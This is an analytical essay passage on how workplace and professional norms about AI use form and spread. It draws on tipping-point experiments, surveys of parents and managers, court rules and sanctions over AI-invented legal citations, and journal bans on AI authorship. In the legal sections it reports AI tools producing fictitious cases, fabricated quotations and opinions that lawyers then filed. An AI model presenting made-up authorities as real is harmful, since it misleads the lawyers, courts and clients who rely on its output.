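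Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. A cascade could start even in a group where nobody was willing to go first, because someone eventually joined on a whim. So a single missing person probably matters less in a real office than in Granovetter's example. Who can see whom may matter more. If the only colleague with a threshold of 1 works in a different building from the first user, she sees nobody using AI and doesn't join.

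### When people hide what they do

People adopt AI when they see enough others using it, but many users hide their use because they expect others to think less of them. In the earlier example, 100 colleagues have thresholds from 0 to 99. If the twentieth to adopt keeps it secret, the next colleague sees only 19 users instead of the 20 they need, so adoption stops at 20 people.

Secrecy doesn't always slow adoption, though, because people guess at what they can't see. Students, for example, seem to exaggerate how much others misuse AI. If associates assume that half the firm secretly drafts with AI, everyone with a threshold of 50 or less has reason to start, even if no user is visible. These new users have the same reasons as others to keep quiet about it. Using AI and admitting to it can therefore spread at quite different speeds, and most of a firm could end up drafting with AI while almost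 nobody says so.

The economist Timur Kuran studied this kind of gap in *Private Truths, Public Lies*. His term for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure is "preference falsification." The legal scholar Cass Sunstein builds on Kuran's work in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), which compares a norm to a tax on certain behaviour. When a norm keeps people from showing what they think, public agreement is more fragile than it looks, because a small shock can make it easier to speak up. Each person who then speaks up makes it easier for the next, until people who follow the old norm meet disapproval. Sunstein calls this process a norm bandwagon, and he calls the rapid shift to a new norm a norm cascade. His examples include the fall of communism and the attack on apartheid.

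Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 associates secretly draft with AI. Ten of them would admit it if one partner said it was fine, and the other 50 would admit it once ten colleagues had. Until a partner says so, the firm appears to have no AI users. Soon afterwards it appears to have 60, although nobody has started or stopped using AI. If the partner meant to change the norm, she is what Sunstein calls a norm entrepreneur.

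A cascade can also spread a rule that most people dislike. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated a norm that a few fanatics supported and the vast majority opposed, with each person deciding whether to comply and whether to enforce it on others. The norm couldn't take over when everyone could see everyone else. When people saw only their immediate neighbours, it could become established in one place and spread from there. Adding more fanatics, or more links between distant people, made this less likely. In a firm whose departments rarely talk, a few strict partners might get an unpopular ban on AI enforced in one department and then the next, even though a meeting of the whole firm would have revealed how few people wanted it.

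### Why late adopters join

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, divides the life cycle of a norm into three stages. First, norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of early adopters. Others then imitate those adopters because they feel pressure to conform and want legitimacy and self-esteem. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

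Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, with women's suffrage as their main example. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. In the next twenty years, 48 more followed, some with no domestic pressure. If AI policies spread in the same way, the hundredth firm to require checking may do so because respectable firms do. The number of firms with such a policy would then be weak evidence that it works.

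Their way of detecting a norm also works for AI use. People who break a norm tend to justify themselves, as the United States did when it explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea. If lawyers at a firm give reasons for having used AI, the norm there is probably against it, and if they later start giving reasons for having written something by hand, the norm has reversed.

### Is a quarter of the group enough?

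Popular accounts of norm change often say that 25% of a group can change the behaviour of the rest. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

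The researchers then added people working for them who always used a different name. In the five groups where this committed minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it was 25% or more, most ordinary participants switched. Between 72% and 100% switched when the minority was 25% to 27%, and all of them switched when it was 31%. In one pair of groups, the minority succeeded in only one, because it had one extra person there.

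A quarter of a group can get the rest to adopt a new name, even when people only want to match their partners, because each person sees only a small sample of the group. Suppose a participant remembers her last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the group uses the new name, the chance that at least 7 of the 12 did so is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. People who switch then become part of the samples others see. When the minority is small, the few who switch go back to the old name before enough others join them.

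Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point rises with the length of people's memories. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so even in this game the tipping point could be anywhere between 21% and 25%. Earlier estimates ranged from 10%, in simulations of language, to 40%, in observational work on gender conventions.

Later experiments varied what people stood to gain and lose. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, had 1,020 students choose between blue and green in 54 groups, usually of 20. Blue paid everyone more at first, so it became the norm. The participants' payoffs then changed one by one until everyone would have earned more if the group had moved to green. Anyone whose colour didn't match their partner's paid a penalty, which grew with the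 number of people in the group who chose the other colour, so the first people to switch risked the largest penalty.

In their model, a person abandons the norm once the share of others who have done so reaches

*f* = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)*b*/*p*

The benefit of the new behaviour is *b*, the maximum penalty is *p*, and γ is the number of rounds by which a person thinks her own switch will bring the change forward. The group's tipping point is the value of *f* for someone who thinks she has no influence (γ = 0). When *b*/*p* is 0.4, the tipping point is 30%, and a person is willing to switch first if she thinks she can bring the change forward by one and a half rounds. When *b*/*p* is 0.14, the tipping point is 43%, and she would have to think she could bring the change forward by more than six rounds.

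Each version of the experiment had six groups:

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from changing | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for those who changed first | 43% | 3 |
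| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 |

Participants who could set the penalty themselves set it too high and raised it further over time, apparently to avoid the cost of the transition. Those who had just lost money from a mismatch were especially likely to raise it. If professionals behave similarly, they could keep punishing AI use even after most of them have come to prefer it.

The poll let people express what they wanted without changing any payoffs, and five of the six groups then changed. Faster news of what others were doing had almost the opposite effect, because anyone tempted to change found out sooner that hardly anybody else had. Seeing how others behave can therefore discourage a group from changing, even when learning what they want would encourage it. A firm hoping to make AI use more open might do better to publish how many associates approve of it than how many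 currently admit to it.

The formula also suggests why a profession might hold out for years and then change abruptly. Suppose *b*/*p* starts at 0.14 and the AI improves. Doubling the benefit lowers the tipping point from 43% to 36%, still just above 35%, where Andreoni and colleagues expected change to become unlikely. Tripling it lowers the tipping point to 29%, where they expected nearly every group to change.

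### Why a naming game is a poor guide to professions

Choosing a name for a face is a convention, like marking AI-drafted passages in grey type, and nobody gains by breaking it. But an associate does gain by skipping the citation check. A committed 25% who always check would set an example for their colleagues, but would also let them skip the check and still benefit from the firm's good reputation. For the same reason, far fewer than 25% skipping the check might be enough to undermine the norm.

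Participants in the naming game also saw their partner's choice after every round, whereas a law partner who receives a memo can't see whether anyone read the cases it cites. The participants were equals who met at random. In a law firm, two senior partners may have more influence than thirty juniors, and a judge or licensing body can decide the matter from outside. It's also unclear whether the 25% would be a share of the department, the firm or the whole profession.

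Participants also had no years of training or professional pride invested in the old name. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that such attachments can create resistance, although adding a bias towards the old name to their model raised the critical mass only slightly. The colour experiment is closer to professional life because participants earned less when they departed from the group's choice, and they decided for themselves whether to lead a change. Most of those who led would have earned more if everyone had stuck with blue. But this experiment too lasted less than 75 minutes, and its participants had no clients to consider.

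### Use can spread without approval

In these experiments people adopted a new behaviour to match others or to earn more. People may also adopt a behaviour they would prefer nobody adopted, because they are afraid of falling behind. The best evidence that this happens with AI comes from experiments with parents that Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

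In the main experiment, 993 US parents each stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. They gave four prices, for the cases where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. For one parent in every hundred the choice was real, and the researchers promised to apply the price for the case closest to the true share. If that price was higher than a randomly drawn sum, the parent got the subscription, and otherwise the parent got the sum in money. Parents therefore could not gain by misstating what the subscription was worth to them.

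On average, parents offered $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by others. From 20% to 80% use, that is an increase of about $11, or more than 60%.

Before saying what they would pay, all the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. About half also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI did nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. Parents who read about the experiment went from expecting AI to improve such skills to expecting harm, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations from the other group. This information had almost no effect on what they would pay, but 57% of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

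An invented example shows how both reactions can make sense. Suppose using AI lowers a teenager's long-term skill by 2 points. If few classmates use it, it gives her a 1-point advantage. If most of them use it and she doesn't, she falls 3 points behind.

| | Few classmates use AI | Most classmates use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 |
| She doesn't | 0 | −3 |

A student's parents will pay for AI once most of her classmates have it, although every family would be better off if nobody had it. If the parents read a warning and raise their estimate of the harm from 2 to 2.5, they will still buy it, because using AI when most others do (−2.5) is better than falling behind (−3). The warning would also make a rule that stops everyone more valuable to them.

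Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each parent would choose AI whatever the others did. In my table, parents wouldn't start on their own. This fits better with a follow-up survey of 200 parents, most of whom said they wouldn't let their child use AI if other children didn't. The difference matters for policy because a school would have to enforce its rule forever in a prisoner's dilemma, but in my table only until use was low, after which parents would have no reason to go back.

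Parents don't seem to have taken widespread use as a sign of quality. In another follow-up, parents who learned that 80% of teenagers used AI didn't rate it significantly higher, or want a ban significantly less, than parents who learned that 40% did. When the researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they still let their own child use AI, the most common type of answer, given by about 20%, mentioned falling behind.

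One reason for caution is that supporting a ban in a survey is free, whereas the prices could cost parents money, so the two measures aren't equally serious. Parents also saw the four levels of use together, which may have prompted them to raise their price with each level. Only about half of those who took the comprehension test understood the pricing method well enough to continue. In a second experiment, which left out the sentence about better writing, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, but the effect was still small.

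Lawyers compete too. If partners judge associates by how much they produce, an associate who thinks AI is eroding her legal skills may still use it for every draft because the others do. Telling her about the harm would then make her more likely to support a limit, but no less likely to use AI. A collective rule would help by protecting people who hold back from being outpaced by those who don't, and it could limit AI use without banning it. Bursztyn and colleagues mention evidence that AI tutors designed to guide students, instead of giving them answers, did little or no harm to later learning, so a school could require that kind of tool. A law firm could set aside some work for associates to do unaided, but it couldn't bind its competitors and might lose clients to them unless a court or professional body made the rule for everyone.

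### Do managers matter more than colleagues?

Managers decide on promotions, so Kornowicz and colleagues expected people to react more strongly to a manager's example than to a colleague's. In their experiment, set in an invented consulting firm, 245 people rated their regret about consulting AI or a senior analyst. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, grouped by whose usual practice the participants had observed.

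| Choice | Colleagues' practice | Manager's practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI, against the usual practice | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| AI, in line with it | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Analyst, against the usual practice | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Analyst, in line with it | 3.13 | 3.28 |

Going against the usual practice added about 0.25 points of regret, and choosing AI added 0.89. The researchers had expected going against the usual practice to add more, as Bogard and Shu had found in earlier experiments. Choosing AI instead of the analyst added 1.14 points when analysts were the usual choice and 0.62 when AI was, so an established practice of using AI removed less than half of the extra regret.

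Regret was 0.16 points higher when participants had observed the manager rather than colleagues, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That comparison doesn't quite show whether a manager's example has a stronger effect, because it combines people who followed the practice with those who broke with it. In the table's averages, which separate the two, going against colleagues added 0.24 points of regret and going against the manager added 0.22. The groups were small, with 22 to 36 people each, but these averages don't suggest that the manager's example had a stronger effect.

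In the story, Kornowicz and colleagues described only what the manager usually did. They deliberately left out what she approved of and gave no hint that she would reward or punish anyone. Real managers show what they approve of and reward or punish people, so the experiment probably understates their influence.

Managers also influence which tools their staff get and how much encouragement staff receive to use AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 2,000 US and UK managers one of three two-minute videos. The videos presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it replaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said whether they intended to adopt AI in their teams and argue for it at work.

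The video about replacing workers reduced these intentions by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. They also became less inclined to hire, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't planning to use AI in place of staff and seem to have wanted to leave things as they were. The productivity video made no difference on average, probably because managers already believed its message. Over 70% had a positive view of AI beforehand, and about three quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. Managers whose teams used AI less did become more willing to argue for it after seeing the productivity video.

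Parents who read about AI's risks kept buying it, while managers who heard about job losses said they would pull back. The parents feared that their own children would fall behind, and managers may feel no comparable pressure about their teams. But the parents' choices could also cost them money, whereas the managers only stated their intentions minutes after watching a video. Nobody followed up to see what the managers did or whether their teams went along.

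Staff don't always accept a new way of working. Merritt and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Atkin and colleagues of football factories in Pakistan, where workers resisted a new cost-saving technology and misinformed the owners about it. Few factories adopted it.

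## How did courts and lawyers arrive at a duty to check AI work?

A court can require everyone who files there to check their AI drafts, which a single law firm can't require of its competitors. American courts already had most of the rule they needed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and similar rules in many state courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments have a basis in law. Since 2023, judges have been working out what inquiry is reasonable when AI wrote part of the filing, and who has to make it.

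### From one fine to a court-wide rule

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Lawyers suing the airline over a personal injury had used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database was limited. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, the lawyers first stood by the cases when challenged. They also submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had written too. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for defending the cases as well as for failing to check them.

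Two months before *Mata*, Brazil's highest electoral court had already fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. But *Mata* became famous, and the software developer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called this naive. By May 2025 Charlotin had found 116 cases in 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

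In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct most states adapt for their own lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion applied existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, and made the required amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer can reasonably check a list of ideas for a cross-examination less thoroughly than a brief, but a hurried lawyer could also decide that a quick skim is enough.

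Individual judges were more specific. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, one judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires a signed statement with every filing on whether anyone used AI to prepare it. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If AI drafted any of the language, they must certify that "the filer or another human" reviewed it for accuracy and that the cited cases exist. A lawyer who checked every case but left out the statement would still violate the order.

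Other courts focused on checking. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* reports that this federal court's AI rule originally applied only to people representing themselves. In October 2025 the chief judge extended it to "all litigants" because licensed lawyers were also relying on AI and the court was seeing more unverified filings. Presumably the court had expected lawyers to check without a special rule. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that judges in that state went further and threatened to end the cases of people who don't independently verify AI's citations and evidence.

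In July 2026, a California appeals court considered whether a lawyer could leave the checking of AI output to a paralegal. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so, and the brief went to the court with fictitious quotations. He argued that his office followed the California State Bar's guidance by having a human verify all AI output. The court responded by quoting the guidance, in a passage reproduced by Reason: "a lawyer must review all outputs produced using AI tools for accuracy". His plan would therefore have been wrong even if the paralegal had checked the quotations. The court fined him $1,500 for failing, among other things, in his "obligation to review personally the principal legal authority" for his argument.

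The California wording is stricter than the Colorado order about who checks. But the court's phrase about "principal" authority covers less than the guidance's "all outputs", so a lawyer could reasonably ask whether someone else may check a minor citation in a footnote.

On 20 November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, adopted the broadest court rule so far on checking AI work. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to a violation by treating the affected argument as abandoned, striking the document or deciding the whole appeal against the person who filed it. It can also impose fines or make that person pay some of the other side's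 legal fees.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit could already act against misuse of AI without a separate rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it rejected an appeal by a woman without a lawyer and gave her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissal. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters, quotes the clerk's explanation that a separate rule was proposed because the court kept seeing unchecked filings, even though lawyers already had to check them. The Fifth Circuit planned a similar rule in 2024 but dropped it after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough.

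A certificate adds little to a lawyer's existing duties to the court. But people often follow a norm only when something brings it to mind, as Bicchieri argues, and signing a statement about citations is a more specific reminder than signing a brief. The table compares what different courts and officials have required.

| Source of the duty | Who must check | What they must check |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado judge's order | The filer or another human | Language drafted by AI, and whether cited authorities exist |
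| Eastern District of Texas | All litigants | The accuracy and quality of information from AI |
| California State Bar guidance | A lawyer | All AI output, including analysis and citations |
| Delaware Court of Chancery | The lawyer, who can't rely on a paralegal | Whether the legal arguments have a basis in existing law |
| Tenth Circuit | A human | All cited authorities and quotations |

The courts agree that someone must check AI's work before a judge sees it, but they have yet to agree on how much of the checking a lawyer can delegate. A paralegal's careful check might satisfy the wording of the requirement in Colorado or the Tenth Circuit, but not in California or Delaware.

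### What the case counts show

Charlotin had identified 712 cases by December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total was 1,455 in May 2026. By late November it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

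The quarterly figures have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases in the database from earlier years. At the end of December 2025 it held 712, so he seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, an increase of about a third. The third-quarter figure would have to rise by only 23% to match the first quarter, so if recent quarters are as incomplete as 2025 was, the true number of cases may not have fallen between the two.

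Even a complete count wouldn't reveal how careful lawyers are. The number of cases is roughly

*C* = *N* × *a* × *e* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of filings, *a* is the share prepared with AI, *e* is the share of those that still contain invented material when filed, and *d* is the share of those errors that a judge notices and discusses in a decision Charlotin can find. Suppose a court system receives a million filings a year. At first, 5% are prepared with AI, 1% of those contain invented material, and *d* is one half, which gives 250 cases. A few years later, 50% are prepared with AI, only 0.2% of those contain invented material, and *d* is unchanged. The count doubles to 500, even though filings prepared with AI are now five times less likely to contain invented material.

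Nobody knows *a* for court filings, so the rise in 2025 could reflect more carelessness or more use. The share that is discovered also varies. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court records are more accessible. He says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The total is also a poor measure of the profession's norms because it includes people without a lawyer, who risk neither a licence nor their standing among professional peers. In Britain, Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. The Guardian reported the following month that most of that year's British cases came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals.

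Charlotin counts a case only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, apart from a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out lawyers who used AI well and those whose errors nobody noticed. An invented case is relatively easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing. If AI cites a real case for something the judge never wrote, somebody has to read the case to find the error. Better tools could therefore reduce the number of cases he counts faster than the number of errors.

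### Why do some lawyers still skip the check?

Judges have made it clear that they think every lawyer ought to verify what AI produces. Yet years after *Mata*, and despite plenty of warning, some lawyers still cite invented cases in their filings. Most lawyers may follow the norm and never appear in the database, so these violations don't prove that it is weak.

One possible explanation is that they don't expect anyone to notice. Let *h* be what the check costs a lawyer in time, *q* the chance that her draft contains an invention, *d* the chance that someone spots it, and *F* what it costs her to be caught. Skipping the check is cheaper for her whenever

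*q* × *d* × *F* < *h*

Suppose the check takes four hours that she could bill at $250 each, one draft in five contains an invented case, and half of those inventions are discovered. Checking then saves her money only if *F* is above $10,000. If a better AI system invents cases in only one draft in twenty, *F* must be above $40,000. Better tools therefore make the check less necessary but also more tempting to skip. A $5,000 fine is below both figures, although the damage to her reputation could cost her far more.

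This calculation fits some behaviour, but an invented case is hard to hide in a court filing because the other side has every reason to look for one. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the opposing lawyers exposed the errors five days after the brief was filed. The calculation also doesn't easily explain repeat offenders. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a ruling on a lawyer of nearly 40 years' experience who had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. He could give no valid reason for not verifying his latest citations, and after those sanctions he can hardly have thought that nobody would check them.

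Time pressure appears in many of the excuses. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio* said he had "limited time for review" because he was in trial. In *Disruptive Resources v. Ballistic Barrier Products*, a patent case in Delaware's federal court, a lawyer at a small firm used AI to draft a reply brief. He jumped between sections while editing and missed a page that contradicted his client's position. Lawyers facing a fine have good reason to emphasise how busy they were, and many equally busy lawyers presumably check their citations. Still, a deadline raises *h* and makes a finished-looking draft especially attractive.

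Some lawyers didn't understand the tools. One who assumed ChatGPT's output was accurate asked it for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument and got a plausible name with an invented ruling (Denver Gazette, 2026). Others may trust products designed for lawyers too much. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 over eight fake citations. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes a description of their source as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

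But ignorance can't explain *Leiske*. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who signed that brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

Lawyers may skip the check because they think their colleagues skip it too. This explanation matters most for the theory of norms, but there is little direct evidence for it. The lawyer in the Denver case said the citations seemed accurate to her because so many of her colleagues used AI. She took their use of AI as evidence that it worked, not that they didn't check it. However, a lawyer who believed that nobody checks would have good reason not to tell a judge.

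The excuses suggest a different belief, that someone else had already checked that particular document. In *Del Biaggio*, the lawyer and the paralegal were each counting on the other. In *Leiske*, the lawyer had handed the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. These people seem to accept that somebody ought to check.

An associate has more reason to check her brief if she believes that her colleagues check theirs, as in Bicchieri's account, but less reason if she believes that a colleague has checked hers. Suppose a lawyer working alone skips the check 10% of the time, while two people sharing a brief each skip it 40% of the time because they count on each other. If they decide independently, nobody checks 16% of the shared briefs. A firm where everyone sincerely endorses checking could then file a larger share of its briefs unchecked than a lawyer working alone.

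No survey has asked lawyers how likely they think they are to be caught, or how many of their peers they think open every case they cite. The excuses come only from people who failed and then had to explain themselves to a judge, so they can't show which belief is most common. They do suggest that publishing how many lawyers check wouldn't solve the whole problem, because it wouldn't tell anyone who was responsible for a particular brief.

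### Honesty after the mistake

Courts have set very different penalties for similar errors. In some of the harshest cases, lawyers repeated the violation or were evasive about it. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge noted that the sanctioned lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. In Ohio, a judge found two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline. Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reports that the judge objected to their "repeated violations".

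By contrast, an Oregon law firm that had filed two invented citations promptly admitted it, took steps to put it right and satisfied the court, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The lawyer in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* told the other side about his mistakes before asking to correct the brief. Judge Choe-Groves declined to sanction him, partly because he "was not evasive", but warned that another AI mistake in the case might bring a penalty. His error was also milder, since he hadn't cited any invented cases.

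Although colleagues and clients tend to trust people less when they admit to using AI, judges seem to treat people better when they admit to misusing it. A lawyer who discovers an invented citation after filing therefore has good reason to report it quickly. But the prospect of better treatment doesn't give her much reason to mention AI in a brief that contains no errors.

### Drafters, signatories and local counsel

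*Leiske* shows how a court decides who is responsible for a brief that several people may have worked on. The plaintiffs' lawyer used AI to revise a brief that he filed on 22 January 2026. After the other side pointed out fabricated quotations and propositions, he filed a corrected version the next day. It removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He then complained that his opponents should have talked to him before going to the judge.

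In July 2026, the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) ordered the signing lawyer to explain who had typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any lawyer had verified the cited text. The answers could affect the penalty, but the duty remained his. The judge called the duties of candor and reasonable inquiry "nondelegable" and wrote that counsel can't meet them "by relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program". Her wording suggests that a check by a junior lawyer wouldn't have relieved him of those duties either.

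The judge also asked to see the firm's AI policy and to know how the firm had told its lawyers about it, because under the Delaware rule a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Brinsa reports that in November the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm. A firm with an AI policy and a training programme may therefore hope to avoid a penalty even when one of its partners receives one.

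Local counsel are in a more awkward position. Lawyers who aren't admitted to a particular court usually work with a local lawyer who is, and who may sign or file a brief that someone else wrote. Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, describes the arrangement in Philadelphia's federal court, where local lawyers swear to make sure their out-of-town colleagues follow the rules.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a separate case in Delaware's federal court. A magistrate judge found that all three lawyers on a brief with AI citation errors had violated the rules of professional conduct. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway, was not fined. The judge therefore held all three accountable but fined only the two who had been in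 a better position to check the brief.

This seems fair to the individual, but local lawyers who can expect leniency when a brief arrives late may have less reason to insist on receiving it early. The finding of a violation is still a deterrent, and a court could strengthen it by asking local counsel to certify which authorities they had personally read.

### When prosecutors and judges get it wrong

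Prosecutors have made the same mistakes as other lawyers. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, and that two judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory". In the United States, an assistant US attorney filed a document with fabricated quotations. He then told the court, without mentioning AI, that he had filed a draft by mistake. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. The office referred him to the unit that decides on discipline.

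Prosecutors have the same duty as private lawyers, and misleading the court is an aggravating factor for both. But a private lawyer's fine usually appears in a public ruling, whereas the Justice Department's published summary ends with the referral and doesn't name the AI platform. The public and other prosecutors therefore have less chance to learn what happens to a prosecutor who breaks the rule.

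Courts have also failed to check their own AI-assisted work. In October 2025, two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, acknowledged that staff had used AI to prepare orders that contained serious errors and had gone out without the usual review. Both orders had to be withdrawn or replaced. In a passage that Choe-Groves quotes, a federal appeals court has since recognised "missteps" by everyone from junior lawyers to "judges themselves". The passage refers to ethics guidance on AI that a committee of the federal judiciary issued in February 2026, which includes a section on accountability and verification.

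In principle, then, judges must check as well, but nobody in the courtroom can fine them for an invented citation. The losing side can ask the judge to correct the order, appeal or file a misconduct complaint, and each takes time. The judges also attributed their errors partly to an intern or a clerk, and courts now reject that kind of explanation from lawyers who blame a paralegal. There may be good reasons to make judges difficult to punish, since judicial independence depends on it. But a lawyer who compares how judges and lawyers are treated could reasonably conclude that the duty is stricter for people with less power.

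### What lawyers can now delegate

Judges have largely accepted that lawyers will use AI for research and drafting. The Delaware Chancery judge called it "a powerful tool to streamline legal practice" while ordering an explanation for its misuse. Choe-Groves accepted that a lawyer might use it to ease the workload at a small firm. In the cases described here, the judges objected to how lawyers failed to check drafts or how they behaved once someone found the errors, not to the use of AI itself.

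Lawyers can't delegate the final responsibility for what they file, but much else is still unsettled. A paralegal can help find errors, but courts differ on whether a paralegal's check is ever enough. It's also unclear how closely a lawyer must review AI's legal reasoning when every citation is real. An argument can be wrong even if every case in it exists, as the lawyer in *Disruptive Resources* found. The Tenth Circuit's rule, as proposed in September 2026, covered legal analysis as well as citations, but Henderson's account of the adopted version mentions only authorities and quotations.

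Disclosure is the most contested of the four choices a lawyer makes about AI. The lawyers who opposed the Fifth Circuit's plan thought the ordinary rules were enough, and a lawyer who has verified everything can fairly ask why a judge needs to know which software she used. If only filings that involved AI need a certificate, as the Tenth Circuit proposed, the certificate also reveals that the lawyer used AI, and a judge who distrusts AI may read the brief less generously. The Colorado order avoids part of this problem by requiring a statement from every lawyer, whether or not they used AI.

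## What counts as acceptable AI use in research?

Academic publishers took only a few months to agree that AI can't be an author, while courts are still working out who must check AI's citations. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by mid-January 2023 *Nature*'s reporters had found at least four papers and preprints that listed it as an author. On 24 January, *Nature* ruled this out because authors are accountable for their work and a tool can't be. *Science* announced the same rule two days later. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, followed in February, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors in May.

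Ganjavi and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2024 that 87 of the 100 top-ranked journals had guidance on generative AI, and 98% of those barred listing AI as an author. Only 24 of the 100 largest publishers had any guidance. So the most prestigious journals moved first, which is consistent with a rule that spreads by imitation. But the medical editors' criteria already required every author to agree to answer for the work, and a journal that applied them to ChatGPT would have reached the same conclusion without copying anyone. Probably both happened, and journals took their reasoning from the old criteria and their wording from the early statements on AI authorship.

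The rule was also unusually easy to establish, because anyone can see who is on a byline and researchers lose nothing by leaving ChatGPT off it. Requiring disclosure is harder, since readers can't see whether an author used AI and tend to trust authors less when they admit it.

### Where the journals' rules diverged

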